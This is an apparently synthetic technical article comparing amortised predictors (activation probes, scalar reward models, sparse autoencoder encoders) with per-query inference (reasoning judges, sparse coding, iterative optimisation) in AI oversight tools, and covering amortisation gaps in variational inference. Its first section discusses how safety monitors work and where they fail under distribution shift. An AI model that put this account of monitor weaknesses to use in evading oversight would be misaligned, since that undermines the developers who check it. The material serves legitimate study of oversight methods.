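# Amortised and per-query inference in AI oversight tools

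## Fixed predictors and case-by-case inference in oversight tools

Developers of large AI models check them with other programs. Some of these oversight tools score a model's answers during training, some monitor its conversations for misuse after release, and some translate its internal activity into terms that a person can inspect. Each tool turns a case (a response, a conversation, a vector of internal activity) into a judgement in one of two ways. In amortised inference, developers train one function on many cases beforehand, and the tool judges each new case with a single fixed pass of that function. In per-query inference, the tool runs new computation for each case, through optimisation, search, sampling or written reasoning. Amortised inference takes very little computation per case, but the quality of its answers is limited by how well the function generalises from its training cases.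 Per-query inference takes more computation for every case, and the improvement in its answers varies from tool to tool.

When a chat assistant writes a script for scanning a network, the company behind the assistant has to decide whether to let the response through. The script could help a security team scan its own machines or an intruder scan someone else's.

It could use an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a model that is already running. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. As the model processes a text, each token (a word or piece of a word) produces a vector of activations $x_j$ at a chosen middle layer. The simplest probe multiplies each vector by a learned weight vector $w$, averages over the $n$ tokens,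 and squashes the result into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\Big)$$

If $s$ exceeds a threshold, the company intervenes. Training fixes $w$ and $b$ once, by minimising the error on labelled examples, after which only the activations differ from case to case. The assistant computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation, whereas a second language model of similar ability could double the total. Kramár and colleagues studied users' prompts and left model outputs to future research, but the calculation is the same for outputs.

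The company could also give the response to a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight language models that take a written policy and a piece of content, write out their reasoning, and then give a verdict. For the scanning script, such a model might work through what the code does, whether anything in the conversation suggests permission to scan, and which clause of the policy applies. If the company rewrites the policy, the model uses the new wording for its next verdict, whereas a probe would need new labels and retraining.

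### Definitions

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the contrast a general mathematical form. Let $x$ be the case, $z$ a candidate answer, and $J(z, x)$ an objective that measures how bad $z$ is as an answer to $x$. The best answer is

$$z^*(x) = \arg\min_z J(z, x).$$

Per-query inference solves this problem separately for each $x$. A typical method starts from a guess and improves it step by step using $z^{t} = z^{t-1} - \alpha \nabla_z J(z^{t-1}, x)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Amortised inference learns a function $f_\theta$ with $f_\theta(x) \approx z^*(x)$. Training can fit the parameters $\theta$ by regression on already solved cases, or by minimising the average of $J(f_\theta(x), x)$ over the training cases, which needs no solved examples.

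A trained function can save a great deal of computing time. Amos cites a small image model for which the trained function took 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of 1,024 cases, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

Training makes $f_\theta$ perform well on average over the cases it covered, but this doesn't guarantee a good answer in any particular case, least of all one from outside the training distribution. The amortisation gap is how much worse the trained function's answer to a case is than the best answer the same family allows for that case.

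Amos also divides trained functions into fully amortised and semi-amortised models. A fully amortised model maps $x$ straight to an answer and never evaluates $J$ after training. A semi-amortised model still evaluates $J$ when in use, usually to improve on a learned starting point over several steps.

### Where the term came from

Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, used the term "amortized inference" for algorithms that do some computation in advance so that later queries about a probabilistic model run quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, applied the idea to human psychology. They pointed out that general-purpose inference algorithms are "memoryless", meaning that answering the same question twice takes as much work as answering two different ones, and they doubted that human brains waste effort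 in this way.

To test this, they told 146 people about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe, and asked who had probably defected. One hard question contained an easier one as a step. When the easier question came first, people's answers to it predicted their answers to the hard one, though weakly (a correlation of 0.28). When it came afterwards, the correlation disappeared. In a second experiment, people answered the hard question faster if they had already seen the easier one.

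In this account, people reuse stored answers. In machine learning, "amortised" inference reuses a trained function instead. *Amortized Variational Inference* (Ganguly, Jain and Watchareeruetai, 2022) traces the link between the two uses of the word. Variational inference takes a probability distribution that is too complex to compute and approximates it with the closest member of a simpler family. The traditional method optimises separate parameters for each observation, so it is memoryless in Gershman and Goodman's sense. The amortised method trains one function, usually a neural network, whose parameters all observations share. These parameters retain the results of past optimisation, so a new observation doesn't need its own.

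The idea reached AI safety largely through a blog post, *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022), which its author later reposted on a forum. "Direct" optimisation means searching for the best response to the situation at hand, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of moves. The post's main claim, made about AI agents, was that direct and amortised systems fail differently. With enough computation, a direct optimiser can behave quite unlike it has before, while an amortised one outside its training data performs only as well as its learned function generalises. The forum version, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, adds that with unlimited computation a direct optimiser finds the best solution to the problem, while an amortised one finds the best prediction of a solution that can be made from its training data.

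A footnote to the original post suggested that language models prompted to reason step by step were showing a rudimentary form of direct optimisation. In a later forum discussion of the same idea, a poster described test-time reasoning as amortisation in reverse, but was unsure whether this was a proper use of the term. Training a model on questions paired with bare answers uses computation in advance to learn a shortcut between them, while writing out the steps uses computation when the question arrives. Academic work has since moved in the same direction. *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026) starts from the observation that performance on the hardest reasoning tasks improves too slowly with pretraining alone. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the field, proposes treating written thoughts as hidden variables and test-time reasoning as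 inference under a limited budget.

### Four kinds of tool

A reward model assesses the quality of a response to a prompt, and developers use its assessments to train a language model towards better responses. The fixed version is a scalar reward model, which scores a response with one number $r(x, y)$ in one forward pass. It usually learns from pairs of responses that people have ranked, on the assumption that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))$ (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*). The per-query version is a reasoning judge, also called a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out reasoning before it scores or compares responses. This can take hundreds of tokens per verdict.

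Monitors check all or part of a conversation while a system is in use and can raise an alarm. The operator may then block a response or send the case to a person. Some monitors run the same small classifier over all traffic, while others use more compute by having a language model reason in writing about whether an exchange complies with a policy. OpenAI has an internal tool of the second kind called Safety Reasoner. In domains such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first select the content it reviews. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

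The term "monitor" describes a role, and the component that makes the judgements is often a classifier or probe, which takes text or activations and returns a category or a probability. To train a conventional text classifier, developers collect thousands of examples and label them according to a policy. The classifier never receives the policy as input, so it has to learn the rule from the labels. Some probes are more elaborate than the averaging formula above. An attention probe, for instance, computes each token's weight from the activations, so the weights differ between prompts. It is still amortised, because training has fixed the rule that produces the weights. For per-query inference, developers give the same content to a language model with instructions and let it reason before it answers.

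Interpretability encoders work on a model's internal activity and give no verdict on a response. The input is one activation vector $y$. The output is a short list of active features $h$, ideally ones that a person can recognise as concepts. The usual assumption is that $y$ is roughly a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary $W$, the set of feature directions from which an activation vector is rebuilt. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained encoder computes $h$ in one pass and a decoder rebuilds $y$ from it. The per-query counterpart is sparse coding, which Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, write as

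$$h^* = \arg\min_h \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Wh \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. A solver such as FISTA typically starts from $h = 0$ and alternates gradient steps with a thresholding step that sets small values to zero, until $h$ converges. It does this separately for every activation vector. According to *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the SAE gives up some precision for speed. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports about 1.8 million tokens per second for a trained encoder on one graphics processor, compared with 13,000 for an iterative solver with the same dictionary.

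### Reasoning judges also have fixed weights

The contrast is less sharp for reasoning judges than these descriptions suggest. Like the probe's weights, those of gpt-oss-safeguard stay fixed between cases, and each token it writes comes from a forward pass through the same network. Its way of reasoning is also learned. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the tool it is modelled on, by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts, so past cases shaped the steps it takes on new ones. Unlike a probe, gpt-oss-safeguard makes many passes, each of which can build on what the earlier ones wrote, and it can use more passes on harder cases.

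Wu and colleagues built a judge that does both fixed prediction and case-by-case inference with one set of weights. Given two responses, the model names the better one, A or B, in its first token. If its confidence is low, the system appends the word "tie" to the prompt, and the same network then reasons at length before deciding. The amount of computation doesn't clearly separate the two approaches either. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), turning on a judge's thinking mode raised its computation to 1.82 times the baseline, while leaving the mode off and adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised it to 8.16 times the baseline.

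Optimisation methods can also combine fixed prediction with case-by-case inference. A semi-amortised model that takes five steps from a learned starting point is part predictor and part solver. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* raises the possibility that even a single forward pass might contain an iterative algorithm, but adds that the pass's fixed length makes powerful search inside it difficult. Sparse coding also depends on earlier training, since its dictionary normally has to be learned from data. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' controlled experiments, the learned dictionary limited the results more than the inference method did. It is therefore more accurate to place these methods on a scale, with a linear probe at one end, a solver run until it converges at the other, and reasoning judges at various points between.

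### Whether there is an objective to check against

A sharper division separates tools that have a stated objective from tools that do not. In variational inference, anyone can score a candidate approximation $q$ on a given case $x$ with the evidence lower bound,

$$\mathcal{L}(q; x) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x, z) - \log q(z \mid x)].$$

This equals $\log p(x)$ minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the true distribution. Since $\log p(x)$ does not depend on $q$, a higher value means a closer approximation, and an engineer can compare approximations without knowing the true distribution. Similarly, in sparse coding, an engineer can put the SAE's features and the solver's features into the formula for $h^*$ and see which gives the lower value. Neither test needs a human label, and both can be run on a new case as soon as it arrives.

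A judge relies on a rubric or policy and its own interpretation of how the text applies. Suppose the probe passes the network-scanning script and the reasoning model flags it. The company can't use a formula to score "harmful" and "harmless" and pick the lower score, because the dispute is about how the policy applies to the script. Running the judge again, or for longer, only produces more judgements from the same model. The confidence signal in Wu and colleagues' system also comes from the model itself, through the probabilities it assigns to A, B and other tokens. Human labels can settle the disagreement, and researchers use them to evaluate judges, but they exist only for cases that somebody has collected and labelled.

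Reasoning judges therefore fit neither of Amos's categories. They use extra computation on each case, as a semi-amortised model does, but they have no $J$ to evaluate. *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, a short restatement of the blog post, describes direct optimisation as computing an approximate maximum or minimum of some objective during inference, and reasoning judges are not clear examples of that either. A solver that keeps the best answer it has found so far can never end up with a worse value of $J$ by running longer, but extra computation gives a judge no such guarantee. Wu and colleagues found that existing reasoning judges did worse than scalar reward models on the easy cases of one benchmark.

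Researchers can measure the amortisation gap for an SAE encoder, but the term is only a metaphor when applied to a reward model or a monitor. For those tools, they can compare accuracy on a labelled set, but they can't be sure the result holds for unlabelled cases.

An objective that can be computed may still be the wrong one. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, prove that shuffling the patches of an image does not change the value of the standard SAE objective for image models. The objective therefore does not favour a feature that covers a whole staircase over one that covers scattered bits of it, and even a perfect solver would not correct this. Checking against $J$ reveals poor inference but not a poor choice of $J$, though an engineer can tell the two faults apart by running the solver for longer and seeing whether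 the problem goes away. When a judge gives a bad verdict, however, more computation will not reliably show whether the fault lies in its reasoning or in the policy.

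## The amortisation gap in variational inference

Variational inference has a computable objective, so researchers can measure how much accuracy a trained predictor loses on a particular case and separate that from the loss due to a narrow family of answers. Most measurements come from variational autoencoders, generative models that pair a trained predictor with a model of the data.

### Latent variables, the posterior and the encoder

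A latent variable model explains each observation $x$ by something unobserved, $z$. In a simple model of text from Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, $z$ is one of $K$ clusters, and each cluster has its own word probabilities. The prior $p(z)$ gives the share of sentences in each cluster, and $p(x \mid z)$ gives the probability of a sentence within a cluster. The posterior $p(z \mid x)$ runs the other way, from a sentence to the clusters that might have produced it. By Bayes's rule,

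$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z)\,p(x \mid z)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(z=k)\,p(x \mid z=k).$$

A computer can add up the $K$ terms when the number of clusters is moderate. If $z$ is a vector of real numbers and a neural network defines $p(x \mid z)$, the sum becomes an integral that generally has no exact solution.

Variational inference therefore approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$, often a Gaussian with independent coordinates. For every $z$, $\log p(x) = \log p(x, z) - \log p(z \mid x)$. Averaging over $z$ drawn from $q$, and adding and subtracting $\log q(z)$, gives

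$$\log p(x) = \mathcal{L}[q] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(z \mid x)),$$

where $\mathcal{L}[q]$ is the evidence lower bound. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}[q]$ can't exceed $\log p(x)$. Both are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

In a variational autoencoder, the trained predictor is a network called the encoder. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it as predicting the optimal mean and standard deviation for any input. A second network, the decoder, defines $p(x \mid z)$. Training adjusts both networks to raise the average bound.

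### Two sources of error

Let $q$ be the encoder's answer for a case and $q^*$ the best answer in the same family. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, call the total shortfall, $\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q]$, the inference gap. They split it at $\mathcal{L}[q^*]$ into two parts that add up to the whole:

$$\text{amortisation gap} = \mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q], \qquad \text{approximation gap} = \log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*].$$

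The approximation gap equals $\mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p(z \mid x))$, and if the model stays the same, only a richer variational family can reduce it. The amortisation gap is the extra divergence from using $q$ instead of $q^*$, and either a better encoder or per-case optimisation can reduce it.

A small example makes the split concrete. Suppose that an unknown quantity $z$ follows $N(0,1)$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that an instrument reports $x = z + \text{noise}$, where the noise has known variance $s^2$. The posterior is then exactly

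$$p(z \mid x) = N\!\left(\frac{x}{1+s^2},\; \frac{s^2}{1+s^2}\right).$$

An engineer trains an encoder that sees only $x$, on cases where $s^2 = 1$. It learns to output $N(x/2, 1/2)$, which is the true posterior, so it has no gap on those cases. Then a reading of $x = 2$ arrives from a better instrument with $s^2 = 1/3$. The true posterior is $N(1.5, 1/4)$, but the encoder outputs $N(1, 1/2)$. Writing $m$ for means and $v$ for variances, with subscripts for the encoder's answer $q$ and the posterior $p$, the divergence is

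$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{v_q}{v_p} + \frac{(m_q - m_p)^2}{v_p} - 1 - \ln\frac{v_q}{v_p}\right] = \frac{1}{2}\,[\,2 + 1 - 1 - \ln 2\,] \approx 0.65 \text{ nats}.$$

Since the Gaussian family contains the true posterior, the approximation gap is zero and the amortisation gap is the full 0.65 nats. If the family allowed only a variance of 1/2, its best approximation would be $N(1.5, 1/2)$, with an approximation gap of 0.15 nats and an amortisation gap of 0.50 nats.

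Per-case optimisation removes the amortisation gap by following the gradients of the bound, which for a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$ are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m} = \frac{x - m}{s^2} - m, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{v} - \frac{1}{s^2} - 1\right).$$

At the encoder's output, the derivatives with respect to the mean and variance are 2 and −1, so the mean should rise and the variance should fall. One step of size 0.1 gives $N(1.2, 0.4)$ and reduces the gap to 0.24 nats. After five steps, the distribution is about $N(1.46, 0.25)$ and the gap is 0.003 nats.

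The optimiser succeeds because its formula contains the new value of $s^2$. If the engineer had left $s^2 = 1$ in the formula, both gradients would be zero at the encoder's answer, and optimisation would change nothing. An encoder trained on many instruments, with $s^2$ as a second input, could also have learned the general rule and produced the correct answer in one pass.

### How large the gaps are in practice

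Real models rarely have a posterior that anyone can write down. Cremer and colleagues therefore estimated $\log p(x)$ with two expensive sampling methods and kept the higher value. To estimate $\mathcal{L}[q^*]$, they set the encoder aside and optimised $q$ for each image separately, starting from the prior, until the bound stopped improving. They did this for 1,000 training images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and for 100 from a version of CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) with one bit per colour channel. They trained one model with a plain Gaussian family and another with a flexible family, which reshapes a Gaussian through learned transformations. The gaps, in nats, were:

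| Data | Family | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| CIFAR | Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| CIFAR | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On MNIST the two gaps are about equal, and on the harder data the amortisation gap is clearly larger. In a check on simulated data, the likelihood estimates were off by at most 0.1 nats for the first two datasets and 1 nat for CIFAR, far less than the difference between the CIFAR gaps. If the per-image optimiser did not reach the optimum, the calculation would count part of the amortisation gap as approximation gap, so the last column is more likely too low than too high.

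Widening the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the amortisation gap on training images. With the Gaussian family, the gap fell from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST.

The approximation gaps are small because the decoder trains alongside the encoder and can learn a model whose posteriors fit the chosen family. Decoders with more capacity did this better. On MNIST, going from no hidden layers to four cut the approximation gap from 3.90 to 1.63 nats. The relative sizes of the approximation and amortisation gaps may therefore not carry over to problems where the model is fixed beforehand.

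A flexible family can also make up for a weak encoder. Cremer and colleagues trained new encoders with no hidden layers for a fixed decoder. The amortisation gap was 43.22 nats with the plain Gaussian family and 13.10 with the flexible one, while the approximation gap fell only from 1.91 to 0.78. The extra capacity for prediction may therefore explain some of the improvement that other researchers had credited to flexible families' ability to represent complicated posteriors.

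### Larger encoders on unseen cases

The figures above are all for training images. Cremer and colleagues also tracked both gaps over the course of training, using 100 training images and 100 held-out images from Fashion-MNIST. The approximation gap was about the same on both sets, but in every model the encoder overfitted more than the decoder. On held-out images, a model with a larger encoder and one with a flexible variational family ended with similar likelihoods, but the larger encoder's bound was much lower because it had overfitted to the training images.

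Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) found in *Amortized Inference Regularization* that an oversized encoder can harm the generative model, although the evidence above suggests that it only gives poor answers on new data. On MNIST, a larger encoder increased the inference gap on test images from 8.54 to 11.32 nats and lowered their log-likelihood by 0.5 nats. In two variants that drew several samples per image during training, the log-likelihood fell by 0.6 and 0.8 nats. The likelihood depends only on the prior and the decoder, but the decoder learns from values of $z$ sampled from the encoder, so the encoder's overfitting can spread to the decoder.

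Shu and colleagues' remedy was to limit the encoder deliberately. One version adds random noise to the encoder's input during training, which forces it to produce similar outputs for similar images. On MNIST this cut the test inference gap from 8.54 to 6.34 nats and raised the log-likelihood by about 0.5. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, the log-likelihood rose by one nat but the inference gap grew slightly. Too much noise made the models underfit. The datasets were fairly small, which makes overfitting likely, so the result doesn't show that larger encoders always do harm.

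Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, separated the encoder's share of overfitting from the decoder's. They trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST for 1,000 epochs, and its score on test images got steadily worse. Then they froze the decoder and retrained the encoder on the test images themselves, which made the encoder's outputs nearly optimal for those images. With the retrained encoder, the test score hardly worsened over the 1,000 epochs, so most of the overfitting was in the encoder.

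They call this loss the amortised inference generalisation gap and distinguish it from the amortisation gap, which can exist on training data too. An encoder with too little capacity has an amortisation gap on training and new cases alike, and enlarging it helps. But even an encoder that is perfect on its training cases can be wrong on new ones, and enlarging it may make this worse. Both problems are shortfalls from $q^*$ on individual cases, but a test on training data will reveal only the one caused by too little capacity.

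Retraining on test data isn't practical, so Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder on an equal mixture of real images and images generated by the decoder, which can supply as many as needed. On MNIST the method lowered the test score from 0.200 to 0.187 bits per pixel (lower is better), compared with 0.191 for the best setting of Shu and colleagues' noise method. On CIFAR-10 the gain was proportionally smaller, from 4.592 to 4.572 bits per dimension.

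They also compared the improved encoder with per-case optimisation in an image compression program, where a better bound means a smaller file. To match the improved encoder, the ordinary encoder needed seven gradient steps per MNIST image, which raised compression time by 117%, and eight per CIFAR-10 image, which raised it by 46%. Better training gave the same benefit without slowing compression. Starting the gradient steps from the improved encoder made the files even smaller.

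More recently, *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) proposed a second network that reads each input and adjusts the encoder's parameters for it in a single forward pass, without any optimisation. The method reduced the amortisation gap on synthetic and real data. The paper also shows theoretically that the new encoder can represent everything the standard one can, but extra capacity doesn't by itself protect against overfitting.

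### When one function can give every optimal answer

For some models, no encoder can close the gap, however large it is and however well it is trained. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference: When and Why?*, worked out which models these are. Suppose that a dataset has observations $x_1, \dots, x_N$, each with its own latent variable $z_n$, and that per-case optimisation finds the best parameters $\nu_n^*$ for each one. An encoder $f$ matches this result only if

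$$f(x_n) = \nu_n^* \quad \text{for every } n.$$

This requires that a function with this property exists, which depends on the model, and that the network is flexible enough to represent it. No such function exists if two equal observations have different optimal answers, because a function gives the same output for the same input. In the instrument example, the optimal answer for a reading of 2 is $N(1, 1/2)$ with one instrument and $N(1.5, 1/4)$ with the other, so no function of the reading alone can be right for both.

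Margossian and Blei prove that such a function exists, in general, exactly when the model has the form

$$p(x, z \mid \theta) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(x_n, z_n \mid \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for parameters that all observations share. In this form, each observation depends only on its own latent variable and on $\theta$. The standard variational autoencoder fits this description.

The rest of the dataset may still affect each answer, as long as it affects all of them through the same function. In one of their examples, $x_n$ is a shared offset $\theta$ plus $\tau z_n$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, where $\tau$ is a known constant. The optimal mean for $z_n$ is

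$$\frac{\tau}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\,(x_n - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of all observations. Since $\bar{x}$ is the same for every $n$, the encoder can store it as a constant. It needs only three learned numbers (a slope, an intercept and a variance), whether there are ten observations or ten thousand.

A hidden Markov model doesn't meet the condition. Each hidden state $z_n$ depends on the previous state $z_{n-1}$, and each observation depends on the current state. If the same observation appears at positions 3 and 40, its neighbours may suggest different hidden states, so the two positions need different approximate posteriors. Giving the encoder a window of neighbouring observations doesn't fully solve the problem, because identical windows can occur in different surroundings. Every observation affects the inference of every hidden state by an amount that varies with position,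 so there is no common quantity like $\bar{x}$ to store.

Margossian and Blei prove that for some hidden Markov models no function of only part of the sequence can close the amortisation gap, and they argue that this holds generally. An encoder that reads the whole sequence closes the gap trivially, but the method is then no different from optimising each answer separately. The proof does not establish how large the remaining gap is.

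In sequence models where $z_n$ depends on the previous observation instead of the previous hidden state, an encoder that reads both $x_{n-1}$ and $x_n$ can be exact. In one experiment, a network with four units per hidden layer closed the amortisation gap when it received both values, while a network with 20 units per layer failed to close it when it received only $x_n$.

The amortisation gap also depends on how the encoder summarises its inputs. Neural processes are networks that learn to predict a function from $n$ observed points, and many of them average the points' features into one vector. According to *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026), averaging loses information that the correct posterior variance depends on, which leaves a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Averaging products of pairs of features keeps that information, and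 the gap then shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$. In experiments, the gaps shrank somewhat more slowly, at rates of about $n^{-0.81}$ and $n^{-1.75}$.

Margossian and Blei also fitted a model to 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, and an encoder with at least 64 units per hidden layer reached the same bound as per-case optimisation. The gaps that Cremer and colleagues measured on Fashion-MNIST therefore don't reflect a fundamental limit for this kind of model. Both results are for training images, and Margossian and Blei leave open the question of accuracy on new data.

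One suggested informal check on a trained encoder is to run a few steps of per-case optimisation from its answers and see whether the bound improves. If it does, the encoder may be too limited, or training may have settled on a poor local solution. A lack of improvement is weaker evidence, because on hard problems the bound can take many steps to rise.

### Refining the encoder's guess

The same steps can become a permanent part of inference. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, train a model in four steps:

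1. The encoder reads $x$ and outputs initial parameters $\lambda_0$ for $q$.
2. Gradient ascent improves them $K$ times, using $\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha \nabla_\lambda \mathcal{L}(\lambda_k; x)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
3. The training program updates the decoder to raise the bound at the final parameters $\lambda_K$.
4. It then passes the error signal back through all $K$ steps to the encoder, which learns starting points from which refinement ends well.

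After training, only the first two steps run. Kim and colleagues tested the method on questions from Yahoo, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The semi-amortised model scored 60.4 with 20 refinement steps, against 62.5 for an ordinary variational autoencoder and 61.6 for a language model without latent variables. A version that refined the encoder's guesses but left out the fourth step scored 62.7, no better than the ordinary model.

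Adding optimisation only after training helped much less. Forty steps from a random start improved the ordinary model from 62.7 to 62.3, while refinement improved the semi-amortised model, which had trained with it, from 62.0 to 60.4. Running more steps than were used in training gave no further improvement. On Omniglot, a model trained with ten steps from the encoder's guess reached a slightly better bound than one trained with 80 steps from a random start. The main drawback is the extra computation in training, where each update has to go through the decoder several times.

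*Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a network that infers the rules behind a fractal from images of it. Starting optimisation from the network's prediction worked better than starting from random points, even when the random starts had twice the budget. The advantage depended on the test cases sharing structure with the training data. On an outside benchmark that broke several training assumptions, the refined predictions matched the average accuracy of a leading per-image optimiser and failed less often, but the optimiser fitted most individual cases more closely.

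Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, train a network to make the refinements itself. At each step, the network receives the current parameters and the gradient of the bound, and outputs new parameters:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = f_\phi(\nabla_\lambda \mathcal{L}_t, \lambda_t).$$

The network $f_\phi$ could learn ordinary gradient ascent, but it can also adapt the size and direction of its steps. A standard encoder is roughly the one-step version. If every case starts from the same guess, the first error signal is a shifted and rescaled copy of $x$, so the network gets the same information as an encoder. Later steps add information about how well the current answer fits both the data and the prior. In the instrument example, the gradient at $N(1, 1/2)$ is zero for the old instrument and non-zero for the new one, even though both readings are $x = 2$.

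On MNIST, the learned updates reached better answers than standard optimisers on average, and in fewer steps. They also stayed stable for hundreds of steps, although they were trained with only 16. The improvement over a standard encoder was small on MNIST, where the negative log-likelihood fell from 84.14 to 83.84 nats, but on RCV1, a large text collection, perplexity fell from 323 to 285. Gradient ascent with small enough steps will raise the bound on an unfamiliar case, but the learned update rule is not guaranteed to, because it is itself a trained function.

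### Sampling from the encoder's answer

Extra computation can also go into sampling. Importance sampling draws $k$ values $z_1, \dots, z_k$ from the encoder's $q$ and gives each a weight $w_i = p(x, z_i)/q(z_i)$, which corrects for how much $q$ under- or over-represents it. Averaging the weights gives a tighter lower bound on $\log p(x)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{w_1 + \dots + w_k}{k}\right].$$

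*On the Asymptotics of Importance Weighted Variational Inference* (2025) proves that, under a technical condition, the remaining gap approaches $V/2k$ as the number of samples $k$ grows, for any encoder parameters, where $V$ is the variance of the weights after rescaling them to average 1. A worse encoder has a larger $V$, so it needs more samples to reach the same accuracy. In the instrument example, $V$ is about 0.61, so ten samples reduce the gap from 0.65 nats to roughly 0.03.

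Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, use this kind of correction to fit drug-response models, in which each patient has their own hidden parameters. An algorithm that uses the encoder's output directly tends towards the parameters that maximise the bound, which generally differ from those that maximise the likelihood. Their algorithm uses the encoder only to propose samples, which it then reweights. They prove that it converges to stationary points of the likelihood (points where the gradient is zero) without assuming anything about how well the encoder was trained. A stationary point need not be the best solution, and each iteration requires one extra evaluation of the drug model per sample for every patient.

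## How distribution shift affects a fixed predictor

Most of the gaps above were measured on training images or on held-out images of the same kind. Oversight tools often operate under distribution shift, meaning that the cases they are used on differ from their training cases. How much worse a fixed predictor performs depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

In a frequency shift, cases that were rare in training become common, while the right answer to each case stays the same. For example, a cyberattack probe's training data might include few long server logs, and the company might later sell its assistant to network engineers, who often paste in such logs. Training a language model against a judge can have a similar effect, because the model learns to write responses that were rare in the judge's training data.

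New cases are ones that the training process could not have produced. They are hard to tell apart from rare cases when the examples come from users, but a simulator can have an exact limit on what it produces. For example, a program that generates tables with at most ten classes will never generate one with twenty.

When the question changes, the same input can have a different right answer. This happens when the company rewrites its policy on scanning scripts, or, in the instrument example, when a better instrument replaces the old one. The input itself doesn't show the change, so a check of inputs alone will miss it.

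### Where a deployed predictor's error comes from

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) analyses how such shifts affect one type of fixed predictor, the prior-data fitted network. The network receives some labelled rows of a table, called the context, and a new unlabelled row, and outputs a probability for each possible label in a single pass. Developers train it on synthetic tables from a random generator, which picks a new labelling rule for each table. The exact answer for a table averages over all the rules the generator could have used, giving more weight to those that fit the context. The network learns to approximate this average. The per-query alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples possible rules separately for each table.

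The network's excess loss is how much worse it predicts than an oracle that knows the true rule behind every table. If $\lambda$ is the share of deployment cases that the generator could have produced, the excess loss is

$$\text{coverage} + \lambda\,(\text{amortisation} + \text{context} + \text{transport}) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{off-support}.$$

| Term | Meaning | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
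| Coverage | Distance from the true rule to the closest rule the generator can produce | A generator with a wider range of rules |
| Amortisation | Distance from the exact answer to the network's answer, averaged over the generator's own tables | More training, a larger network, or averaging several networks |
| Context | Loss of the exact answer itself, because a limited number of labelled rows leaves the rule uncertain | More labelled rows |
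| Transport | Change in loss when deployment favours tables on which the network does worse or better than average | A training mix closer to deployment |
| Off-support | Loss on tables outside the generator's range, relative to the closest rule it can produce | A wider generator, or an architecture that extrapolates better |

Training on the generator's tables directly targets only one of the five terms, the amortisation error. Coverage and context error don't depend on the network. Transport and off-support error do, so further training may change them. Off-support error can be negative if the network generalises beyond what its generator can produce.

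A classifier network can output any set of class probabilities, so it has no approximation gap, and its amortisation error is an average amortisation gap (with the two distributions in the divergence swapped). The average is always over the generator's tables, even after a shift, so a developer can measure a low error for a network that does badly in use.

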